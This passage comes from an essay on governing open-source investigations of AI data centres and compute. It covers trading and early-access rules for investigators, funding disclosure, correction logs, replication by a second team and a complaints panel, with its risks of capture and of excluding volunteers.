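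Investigators who sign a contract with a confidentiality clause about who is paying them can't later keep a promise of openness, so they need to refuse the clause before signing.

### Findings that move share prices

Share prices depend partly on how quickly investors expect companies to build data centres and fill them with chips. If a satellite image shows that a site will open a year late, investors may expect less revenue for the owner, the builder, and the suppliers of chips and power equipment. In February 2025, analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some American data-centre leases, and shares in several makers of power equipment fell.

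Trading on one's own analysis of public information is generally legal, a principle financial analysts call the mosaic theory. According to the preamble to the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, research based on public data is not in itself inside information, but it can be if the market routinely expects its publication and that publication helps set prices, or if it contains the views of a recognised commentator. A widely followed compute database could come close to that description.

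Someone who trades on a colleague's unpublished findings faces more legal risk. In the early 1980s, R. Foster Winans helped write a *Wall Street Journal* column that often moved share prices. He told brokers what it would contain, and they made about $690,000 by trading before about 27 of the columns were published. Although the column contained no inside information from the companies it covered, the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1987, partly because the newspaper's plans for the column were its own confidential property. The newspaper had a rule making those plans confidential, and a research group without such a rule would find it harder to show that a leaker had taken anything.

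A ban on trading would have to cover more than the analyst who measures the fans. Reviewers, contractors, board members and funders may also see a draft, and any of them could tell a spouse. The ban would also need to cover options, funds concentrated in a few AI companies, and bets on prediction markets. The simplest version bars everyone on the project from holding shares in the companies they study. A milder one bars trading from the day a site enters the work plan until a day or two after publication, and requires staff to report their holdings.

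A ban on selective early access would require investigators to log who saw the draft and when, and to release the report to everyone at the same moment, preferably while the main stock market is closed. The ban would need exceptions. A company needs to see an allegation to answer it, though it doesn't need the publication date or the findings about its competitors. Inspectors and outside reviewers may need to see evidence weeks before the public, and they should agree not to trade on it.

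Such a ban would conflict with the business of SemiAnalysis and other commercial firms, whose clients pay for findings because the public doesn't have them. Selling findings this way is legal, and it funds work that charities might not. A voluntary code could not stop it, but it could require a group that publishes free data to say whether paying clients get any of it earlier. Someone who bets against a company's shares before publishing a critical report should disclose the bet beside the finding, where readers will see it, rather than on a separate page about the organisation.

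### Four possible institutions

Compute investigators could build some oversight of their own. The easiest part would be a common form for disclosing funding, which would list each large funder, what the funder could see or veto, and any shares the team holds. A volunteer could fill it in within minutes. But nobody would check the form, so a dishonest group could leave a line blank.

A public log of corrections takes little extra work, since a careful team already records why its estimates change. But readers can be misled, because a group that admits to 40 errors looks worse than one that admits to none, even though the second may not have looked for any. Comparing groups by their logs is fair only when an outsider has checked a sample of each group's work.

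Replication by a second team would provide that check and is the proposal most likely to improve accuracy. The second team should get the list of sites but not the first team's answers, which could bias its own. If both teams had Epoch's usual margin of error and their errors were independent, about 80% of their paired estimates of power should agree within a factor of about 1.6. In a sample of 20 sites, roughly four pairs would differ by more than that. If ten did, at least one team would be overstating its accuracy.

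Close agreement would be harder to interpret, because two teams that use the same cooling model and the same company announcements will make the same mistakes. The field is also small, as the overlap between FAS and Epoch shows, so the second team might have to come from another discipline, such as power engineering.

Cost limits how much anyone can replicate. According to FAS, commercial satellite images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one image of a ten-square-kilometre site could cost from about $150 to several thousand dollars. The analysts' time would probably cost more. Replicating the work on a few randomly chosen sites each year would be affordable, and teams would have a reason to be careful with every site because they wouldn't know which ones would be checked.

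A complaints panel is the most ambitious option. It could hear complaints from a worker whose photograph was exposed in a database, or from a company that says an estimate is wrong, and publish its decision and reasons. It would need at least an engineer, an editor and someone who understands data protection. It shouldn't be able to order a group to delete a finding, because that would give companies a strong incentive to complain about accurate ones. Wealthy claimants have already used data-protection law against reporters in this way.

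Funding is also the most likely way for the panel to be captured. AI companies could easily pay for the whole panel, but they would then be funding the body that rules on complaints about their critics, including some made by the companies' own lawyers. Fees in proportion to members' income would be safer but might not raise enough. A charitable foundation could cover the difference, but the field depends on a few foundations, and the panel might hesitate to criticise a group that shares its main donor. Publishing the panel's funding and limiting panel members to a single term would reduce this problem but not solve it.

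Fees and paperwork could also shut out volunteers. Residents noticed the turbines in Memphis before any database recorded them, without needing credentials. A panel could give unpaid investigators free membership and require less paperwork, but hold them to the same rules on naming people. It should also consider complaints about people who never joined, as long as it invites those people to reply. If newspapers or governments began to listen only to members, the panel would become a licensing body in practice, and some accurate findings from non-members would go unread.
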